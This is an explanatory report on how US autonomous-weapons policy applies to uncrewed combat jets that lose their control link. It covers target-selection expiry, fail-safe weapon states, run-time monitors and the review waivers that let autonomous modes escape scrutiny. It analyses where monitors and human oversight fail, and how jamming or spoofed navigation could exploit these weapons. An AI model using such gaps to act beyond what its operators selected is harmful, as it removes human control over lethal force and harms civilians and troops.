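The Department of Defense's 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This definition applies whether or not the link is working, so a jet designed to choose new targets after link loss would have an autonomous mode. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any weapon with such a mode now clearly needs review.

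The deletion therefore makes little difference to a jet meant to choose new targets, but it may matter more for one that is not, because the old rule covered what the system did, while the definition covers what it is "intended" to do. A semi-autonomous jet that attacked an unselected target because of a software fault would still fit the definition.

The 2023 text covers such faults under a general duty to minimise failures, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among their causes. It defines minimising as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The 2012 version had a similar general duty as well as its specific rule. Because the 2023 text drops that rule, someone has to decide how often a jet without a link may attack the wrong target.

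The wording on testing also changed. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected; now they have to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises it as weaker. The new wording is at least more realistic, since no number of successful trials can rule out a rare failure.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A jet that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end any engagement it can't complete within those limits. It may continue an attack that it can still complete within them.

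Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the duty to end an engagement, which the policy sets out separately. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

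If the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous in every mode, they do not need senior review. The 2023 text still calls for programmes to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. A careful record would include what the weapons do after link loss.

### No public explanation

Official statements from 2023 do not explain why the sentence was removed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to changes in the department and the world, and to a requirement to reissue directives periodically. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official presenting the update, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). Another official called it "a clarification, not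 a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

Human Rights Watch reports that an unnamed official, at a briefing for campaign groups, explained why the Pentagon had removed a reference to "control". The official said the change was for "technical accuracy", and because people had asked how control differed from judgement. The reason the Pentagon deleted the communications rule remains unknown, since that rule did not contain the word "control".

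The four cases below apply the 2023 text to a jet that has lost its control link. The conclusions are unofficial interpretations, and the numbers are illustrative.

### A missile already in flight

Suppose a controller selects an enemy aircraft 40 km away, the jet fires a missile at it, and the link fails just after launch. Both versions of the directive allow the missile to continue, because a person selected the target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on after launch. Their users must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find only selected targets when it switches on.

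The jet's lost-link plan could undermine those procedures. A missile such as the AIM-120 can receive target updates from the launching aircraft until its own radar takes over. These updates do not travel over the command link, so they can continue after it fails. At an average of 1,000 m/s, the missile would take 40 seconds to fly 40 km, and its radar might switch on after 30 seconds.

If the jet declared its link lost after 16 seconds and immediately turned for home, its radar could lose the target. The missile would then fly for 14 seconds without updates. In that time, a target flying at 250 m/s could move 3.5 km from its last reported position, and the seeker might find a different aircraft. The four-minute wait in the earlier lost-link plan would reduce this risk, because the jet would stay on its route until well after the missile arrived.

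### A selected target and no weapon released

If the link fails after a controller selects a target but before the jet fires, the jet may still attack. The 2012 rule allowed this, and the current definition lets a semi-autonomous weapon control when it fires at a selected target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that crashes into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

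A target selection can go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war.

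At 30 km/h, the tanks could be up to 10 km from where the aircraft saw them. A circle of that radius covers about 310 km² and might contain other tanks. Under the 2023 text, a particular model of tank is not a specific target group, so an aircraft that searched the circle for any tank of that model would arguably be selecting new targets.

The problem arises much sooner with aircraft, because a target flying at 250 m/s covers 10 km in 40 seconds. One sensible test is whether the jet has tracked the target without a break since the controller selected it. If the jet loses the target and later finds a similar aircraft, it is making a new identification. The directive does not make this distinction. Even if the track is unbroken, the commander may have called off the attack or discovered that the target is friendly, and the jet can't receive that information.

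### A new target

A semi-autonomous jet may not attack an enemy fighter that appears after the link fails if no operator has selected it. It also may not attack a fifth aircraft that joins a selected flight of four. A commander can't avoid these limits by authorising attacks on every fighter of a certain model before take-off, because a type of aircraft is not a specific target group.

A jet designed to attack such targets would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review. The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit weapons of this kind. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and that ban would probably rule out such a mode.

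The disagreement is partly about when a human has to exercise judgement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could make those decisions before the link fails. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The objection is especially strong in the case of link loss, because nobody can correct the earlier decisions once the jet is out of contact.

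### An attack on the aircraft itself

If an enemy fighter fires a missile at the jet from 30 km away, and the missile averages 1,000 m/s, it arrives in 30 seconds. If the link failed when the missile was fired, the jet could spend 16 of those seconds waiting to declare the link lost.

The jet can manoeuvre and release decoys without using a weapon. It can probably also jam the missile's radar, because the 2023 text does not require senior review for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, whether or not an operator is supervising. It is less clear whether the jet may shoot down the missile or fire at the fighter that launched it.

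The 2023 text adds an exemption for autonomous weapons that select and engage equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. An enemy fighter would apparently count as equipment even with a pilot inside. Scharre notes that the new exemption is not limited to "time-critical or saturation attacks", unlike the one for defending crewed platforms and bases. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, warned that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023).

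But the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons. The glossary defines these as weapons designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon system fails. It also lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, so operators arguably must still be able to intervene after link loss. A controller who can't reach the jet can't do that, so a jet designed to shoot at attackers no operator has selected after it loses its link would need senior review.

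A looser reading relies on the word "designed", so that a jet designed for supervision might still count as operator-supervised while its link is down. A journalist writing in Breaking Defense interpreted a different provision, the neighbouring exemption for bases, in a similar way, arguing that it allows a weapon to fire even if the network goes down and its remote operator can't see events or give orders.

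The stricter reading fits the definition better, because link loss is one of the most predictable failures of a remotely supervised weapon. The Pentagon has not published its own interpretation. A programme could avoid the uncertainty by seeking senior approval for a self-defence mode that works without a link.

### Building the limits into the aircraft

Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how their users operate them. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire attack on their own, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision. If such a drone loses its link while waiting for that decision, its software must treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

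One way to enforce this is to make the weapons safe, meaning that they can't fire. The trusted flight software could control a switch in the power supply to the release circuits and open it when valid messages stop. The mission software couldn't close the switch. The Australian guidance on safe states for weapons addresses link loss more directly than the current US directive.

The switch could have a shorter timer than the link timeout. In the earlier example of an aircraft that blocks its own antenna ten times an hour, a three-second timer would make the weapons safe unnecessarily about twice an hour. That would be tolerable if it only delayed a shot, but a jet that went home that often would be useless. When the link returned, the controller would have to re-arm the weapons, so that an old attack did not resume by itself. The main drawback is that an enemy could disarm every jet within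 jamming range.

Expiring authorisations are less drastic. When a controller selects a target, the jet would receive an authenticated message that identifies the target, the permitted area and the expiry time. Before each shot, its computer would enforce the rule

□( f → (s ∧ g ∧ a ≤ E) )

where f and s have the same meanings as before, g means that the target is inside the permitted area, a is the age of the selection and E is its maximum age. This rule applies with or without a link, and it adds the time and area limits that the 2012 rule lacked.

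If planners rely on a target's last known position, they can calculate the maximum age as

E = r ÷ v

where r is how far the target may move before the selection becomes unreliable, and v is its speed. If r is 2 km, the selection lasts four minutes for a tank moving at 30 km/h but only eight seconds for an aircraft flying at 250 m/s. A jet 100 km from the tank needs nearly seven minutes to reach it, so the authorisation would expire on the way. A parked aircraft or a building could have a much longer limit. Designers could also allow more time while the jet's own sensors keep an unbroken track of the target.

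The computer should measure a selection's age with its own timer. Otherwise, an enemy could use false satellite signals to set back the jet's clock and keep an old authorisation valid.

Geographic limits depend on accurate navigation, because the jet usually works out a target's position from its own. If its calculated position could be off by 320 m, planners should shrink the permitted area by at least that much on every side. That margin would not protect against false signals that shift the position by 5 km, so the jet should make its weapons safe if the navigation checks disagree.

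These checks are an unusually simple form of run-time assurance because the jet can hold fire at any moment before release. By contrast, a jet heading towards a border may already be too close to turn away. The Air Force could also keep the same checks when it changed the mission software. However, the checks can't establish whether the object on the jet's sensors is the selected target. If the recognition software mistakes a fuel truck for a selected tank, the jet could pass every check and still attack the wrong vehicle.

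### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

The memorandum does not mention lost links, but two of its requirements could conflict when a link fails. It calls for military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A controller can do neither without a link, which is an argument for making the weapons safe. The memorandum also orders officials to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. If jamming automatically made a jet's weapons safe, an enemy could arguably disable or degrade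 the jet by jamming its link.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the continuous link to an operator is the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them become useless once an enemy cuts it. The paper is describing drones that need constant guidance. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft should be able to fly home without the link, but it would stop receiving newly selected targets.

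CSIS wants the new directive to broaden the definition of autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This could matter if a program on the ground chooses a target and sends it to a jet just before the link fails. The jet would be carrying out a stored order, but no person would have chosen the target. The current text already defines an operator as a person, so the attack should not count as semi-autonomous. The CSIS definition would make it clearer that the program on the ground also needs review.

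Just Security proposes a narrower change, a clearer limit on what counts as a specific target group. That would help with the scattered tanks, especially if the Pentagon also explained when a selection expires.

The updated rules may soon apply to a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon is setting up the command to bring its drone efforts under one headquarters, and aims for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

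A law passed since early 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and give the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the Pentagon restores the lost-communications rule or loosens the remaining limits, those committees should therefore learn why, even if the public does not.

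## How far certified contingency logic limits an aircraft acting alone

Civil standards treat a lost link as an exception, but under constant enemy jamming it is a normal operating condition, and an aircraft may spend much of its mission in contingency behaviour. Suppose a jet loses its link twice an hour at random moments, as in the earlier jamming example. If it always went home, it would finish a 30-minute task only about 37% of the time, so jamming alone would defeat most missions. If it always carried on and each loss lasted ten minutes, it would fight unsupervised for about a third of the time.

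The pressure to let an uncrewed jet continue its mission after its link fails is strong. DARPA's *CODE* reports that most US drones need continuous control by a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, which makes it harder to fight mobile targets under jamming. Collins Aerospace's mission software has flown on the YFQ-42A, and *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today*, from its parent company RTX, advertises a "bias for action" that keeps missions going in contested environments. Aircraft are also becoming more capable of continuing alone. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

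Crews may also stop transmitting deliberately to avoid detection. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide recommends that an uncrewed system distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one. Otherwise, a jet might return to base whenever crews on its own side turned off their radios.

### What certification can constrain

Certification works best when a limit is a number that the jet can measure with its own sensors. The rules below are illustrative.

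| Behaviour | Example of a rule | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stay between 150 and 300 m/s | Airspeed sensors |
| Altitude | Stay above 3,000 m except near an airfield | Altimeter |
| Boundary | Never cross the border | True position |
| Route | Stay within 1 km of the stored line | True position |
| Flight termination | Fly to a listed crash site if no airfield is in reach | Fuel reading, true position and a current map of where people are |
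| Tactical choice | No complete rule | What the enemy does next |
| Validity of an order | Stop six minutes after last contact | Decisions that a commander makes elsewhere |
| Identity of a target | Attack only if the recognition score is above 0.99 | How closely the scene resembles the training data |

Speed and altitude are the easiest to constrain, because the jet measures them directly and can usually correct them within seconds. Boundaries and routes are just as easy to state, but an enemy who falsifies the jet's position can make it break the rule without detecting the error. An examiner can check the trigger for flight termination and inspect the crash sites in advance, but soldiers or refugees may have camped on one of them by the time the jet needs it.

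Tactical choices are harder because nobody can list the right answers. If ten quantities describe an air fight, such as the distance to each opponent, and engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 10 billion combinations. Simulating them all at one per millisecond would take about 116 days. Somebody would still have to decide what the jet should have done in each, and the answer often depends on the opponent's next move. The Department of Defense's guide warns that functions a machine learns from experience may have no software specification to verify, and that no finite amount of testing can guarantee that every outcome has appeared.

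Better software would not enable a jet that has lost its link to tell whether an order is still valid. The jet can check that the order is genuine and how old it is, but not whether the commander has cancelled it since the link failed. Suppose a jet has the same orders and sensor readings on two flights, but on one of them the commander calls off the task after the link fails. The jet will do the same thing on both flights, so it will be wrong on one of them.

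The accuracy of target identification can at least be measured, though the result may not hold in combat. Suppose recognition software spots 99% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other trucks for launchers. In an area with two launchers and 200 other trucks, it would report about two real launchers and two false ones, so about half its reports would be wrong. A test with equal numbers of launchers and other trucks would have shown 99% accuracy. The guide suggests rejecting any answer outside the model's confidence limits and passing the decision to a human. Without a link, the jet couldn't reach a human, so it would have to hold its fire.

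People also misidentify targets, as the title of Ramos (2026), *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes clear. The paper still argues for human judgement, beginning with an Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009.

### Search's case for surprise

In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search argues for giving mission software more freedom. Search, a US Air Force test pilot writing in a personal capacity, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A.

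Search starts with the lost-link script. Operators know every step of it in advance, so anything else the aircraft does is probably a malfunction. But an "agent", his word for software that works out its own way of doing a task, may do something "both correct and unexpected". An operator who stops every unexpected action prevents the improvisation that the Air Force is paying for. If the service won't let the software improvise, Search argues, it should buy more remote-controlled drones or air-to-air missiles instead.

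In one example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly. An agent might cut across the area to cover more ground, which could be clever or defeat the purpose of the patrol. Aircraft manuals and Pentagon policy teach operators to approve or veto actions that follow programmed rules, but not to judge whether an unexpected action is smart or faulty.

Search therefore wants an "agent manual" that applies to every aircraft using the same kind of software, like the Air Force's existing manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation, which cover many aircraft types. It would rate each task by its difficulty for the agent, which may differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape.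 Simulators would map how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would adjust for differences between simulated and real sensor data. He notes that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not protect against a bug in the latest update.

The manual would also account for how much attention the operator can give. One person can land only one aircraft with a joystick but could perhaps manage hundreds of patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give one instruction every five minutes. Search would rate a task as harder for the agent when it needs more commands than the operator can give.

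He rejects three other solutions. He opposes having senior leaders tell units how to use the aircraft because he thinks the people fighting should decide what is useful. He considers a manual that only said "expect the unexpected" too vague, and Directive 3000.09 too broad to set limits on individual software functions.

### The turn that a pilot overrode

Search's flight test shows how much this argument depends on a working link. In autumn 2025 he was standing by to take over from the agent on what he describes as the first live flight of the shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area, choosing which way to turn to stay there. It made what he calls an inappropriate turn. He commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

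Without a link, something on board would have had to replace him. Supplying the heading would have been easy, because planners had already chosen it and a computer could store it. Recognising the bad turn would have been harder. A run-time assurance monitor could have caught the turn if it was about to take the jet out of its area. But if the jet was going to stay inside the area and had only turned the wrong way for the team's purposes, it had broken no written rule, and the monitor would have let it continue. Search does not specify which kind of turn it was.

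The surest replacement would be to disconnect the agent whenever the link fails and fly the stored heading at once. This needs no judgement, but it also blocks every unexpected action that would have helped. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much good the helpful actions do and how much harm the others do. If nine unexpected actions in ten gain one point each, and the tenth loses 20 points because it might cause a collision, blocking all ten avoids a net loss of 11 points.

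| Response to a surprise | Average result |
|---|---|
| Allow every surprise | −1.1 points |
| Block every surprise | 0 |
| An operator judges each one, correctly 80% of the time | +0.32 points |

With these numbers, the agent's freedom is useful only while somebody can judge what it does. A jet acting alone would do better to block every surprise unless more than 95% of them were good. Under the manual's rule about the operator's attention, a lost link makes any task that needs commands as hard as it can be, because no commands arrive. The manual could still help before take-off, by identifying tasks the agent performs reliably enough to continue alone. Search also leaves target selection and weapon use out of the agent's expected role, so his case for surprise does not support letting a jet choose whom to attack.

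### The case for predictability

The most general objection, from safety engineers, is that software's goals may diverge from those of its operators. The Department of Defense's guide calls it "completely unknown" whether a design can achieve full autonomy while preventing this. The guide recommends keeping a human in command, with a preset safe state as the fallback when the link is lost. Examiners can fully check such a fallback before the jet flies, but they cannot fully check an agent valued for finding answers they did not foresee.

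Other airspace users care more about being able to predict where the jet will be in the next few minutes than about how sophisticated it is. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* warns that manufacturers and operators use different lost-link procedures, which makes drones harder for air traffic controllers to predict, and it favours standard ones. This argument is very strong near airports but weak over enemy territory, where only the jet's own side needs to predict its behaviour. The radio-silent "contracts" that the Mitchell Institute proposed would make the jet predictable in this way.

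Critics of autonomous weapons worry more about responsibility and civilian deaths. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls many AI-enabled weapons black boxes and argues that existing law, written for human decisions, doesn't capture them. One example is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. AI identified the targets, and the drones' maker said of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". The swarm's geographic limit did nothing to protect a person inside it, which is a good reason not to rely on boundaries alone.

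An enemy might also provoke a mistake. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians in a host country, which might then withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. A fixed plan gives the enemy fewer behaviours to exploit, though false navigation signals can still send the aircraft off course.

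These arguments are convincing for weapons, borders and shared airspace. They are less convincing for a jet finishing a photographic run over the sea, where an unexpected turn might endanger nobody and going home would waste the flight.

### Freedom that shrinks with time

One compromise is to let the jet carry on after losing its link but to reduce its freedom as the time since last contact grows. How much this helps depends on how long the jamming lasts. If jamming lasts four minutes on average, with random durations, about 94% of cases outlast a 16-second timeout but only 8% outlast ten minutes. A jet with a ten-minute allowance would therefore keep most of its missions. If the average is an hour, 85% of cases outlast ten minutes, so the allowance hardly helps.

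*Collaborative Autonomy*, from Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory, describes nearly the opposite approach. As satellite navigation and communications degrade, an aircraft's onboard systems use progressively more advanced behaviours, until several aircraft can carry out missions without human control. The two designs are partly compatible, because a jet without a link needs more capability but not necessarily more authority. It could switch on better navigation and threat detection while losing permission to choose new tasks.

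The clock should run from the last time the controller confirmed the task. If every heartbeat reset it, a jammer that let one through occasionally, as in the earlier timeout example, could keep the jet at a high level of freedom.

### Tasks with an expiry time

Tasks can also have their own expiry times. The Department of Defense's guide recommends a time limit, suited to the mission, for targets that an operator has already selected. It also recommends that a weapon with communications trouble select no new targets. Directive 3000.09 contained a similar sentence until 2023.

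The earlier limit, E = r ÷ v, covered a target that moves. Planners need another for a commander who changes their mind. If commanders cancel or change an order c times an hour on average, and planners will accept a probability p that it is out of date, the longest it should last after the last confirmation is

E = −ln(1 − p) ÷ c

With one change every two hours, c is 0.5 per hour. Accepting a 5% chance of carrying out a stale order gives a time limit of about six minutes. For photographs, where a mistake matters less, planners might accept 20%, which gives about 27 minutes. The jet should obey whichever limit ends first. An order can still become stale before then, because the limits only control how often the jet acts on stale orders. Even that depends on planners having estimated c well for a battle that may be changing faster than usual.

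Rules can vary by area too. A jet might manoeuvre freely over enemy territory, keep to a stored corridor near the front line and follow civil procedures at home. If it can't determine which area it is in, it should follow the strictest rule that might apply.

### One lost link, minute by minute

This example combines all three ideas. The jet cruises at 800 km/h, and its base is 400 km behind the front line. When the link fails, the jet is 600 km from base, photographing enemy positions on a run parallel to the front. Two minutes earlier, another aircraft saw a truck-mounted radar, and the controller selected it as a target at the same moment. Planners assume the radar could drive off at 30 km/h and have allowed it 3 km of movement, so that allowance runs out six minutes after the sighting.

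| Minutes since last contact | What the jet does | What its mission software may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives its last message | Anything its orders allow |
| 0.3 | Declares the link lost after 16 seconds, 3.6 km further on | How to finish the run, and whether to attack the selected radar |
| 4 | Makes its weapons safe because the attack permission has expired | How to finish the run |
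| 5 | Comes within missile range of the radar and photographs it without firing | How to finish the run |
| 6 | Ends the run and heads for a meeting point 40 km closer to base | How to avoid threats on the way |
| 9 | Circles at the meeting point and finds no controller | How to avoid threats |
| 10 | Starts its stored route home under flight autonomy | Nothing |
| 20 | Comes within line of sight of the base's radio, which is still jammed | Nothing |
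| 22 | Crosses the front line in an agreed corridor | Nothing |
| 37 | Enters civil airspace 200 km from base and transmits code 7400 | Nothing |
| 52 | Reaches base, holds for up to 20 minutes and lands | Nothing |

The jet needs 870 kg of fuel at last contact to do all this and keep its reserve, according to the earlier formula. With 800 kg, it would have to turn for home almost at once, regardless of the time limit.

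A test team could check every time and boundary in the table, but not whether the radar was still there at minute five. The expiry rule prevented a legitimate shot if it was. If the other aircraft had seen the radar at the moment of last contact, the permission would have lasted until minute six, and the jet could have fired at minute five. If the commander had then called off the attack at minute one, the jet would still have destroyed the radar while obeying all its rules.

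An enemy who discovered the ten-minute limit could jam the control link for longer than that. Planners could vary the limit between flights, but under pressure they might also want to lengthen it or switch it off.

### Changing the limits in wartime

Changing what a jet may do on its own after deployment could be technically very easy. The Department of Defense's guide describes "flexible autonomy", which lets people switch autonomous behaviours on or off without reprogramming the system. They might do this because the rules of engagement have changed, or because experience has raised or lowered their confidence in the software. The guide notes that a design may restrict access to switches for functions that exist to reduce risk. The monitor that stops a jet from crossing a border would be an obvious candidate for such a restriction.

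Changing one setting can disable other functions. In the guide's example, removing an aircraft's remote-control function also removes the checks on all messages to it, and a corrupted message then makes the software fail. The guide therefore recommends that programmes assess the safety functions for every combination of capabilities. Ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, so a sensible design would offer a few tested packages instead of ten independent settings. Evidence from earlier use may also not apply to a new combination. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 after software reused from Ariane 4 failed, in a module the rocket didn't need during flight.

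Who must approve a change depends on what the change does. This is an inference from general policy, because the Air Force has not published its rules for the FQ-42A or FQ-44A.

| Change | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute limit becomes 20 minutes, within a range already tested | Mission planners, under the commander's rules |
| Time limit removed, or an untested combination of settings | The airworthiness authority, and the official responsible for accepting the added risk |
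| Jet may select new targets without a link | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the deputy secretary waives their review |

For the last of these, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the system before formal development (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The system needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

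The officials who conduct that review could approve an autonomous mode in peacetime, while it was switched off, perhaps with conditions on its use. Unless those conditions required a high-level decision to turn the mode on, a commander could later do so without the officials' further approval. If the maker added the mode during a war, the deputy secretary could waive the review.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still sharing little information. According to Breaking Defense, an earlier official statement implied that either no programme had triggered the review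 or any that did had received a waiver.

The law on waivers gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must include the Pentagon's reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration, but it can come after the waiver takes effect. At two flights a day, a jet could fly 60 missions under the new setting before the committees heard about it.
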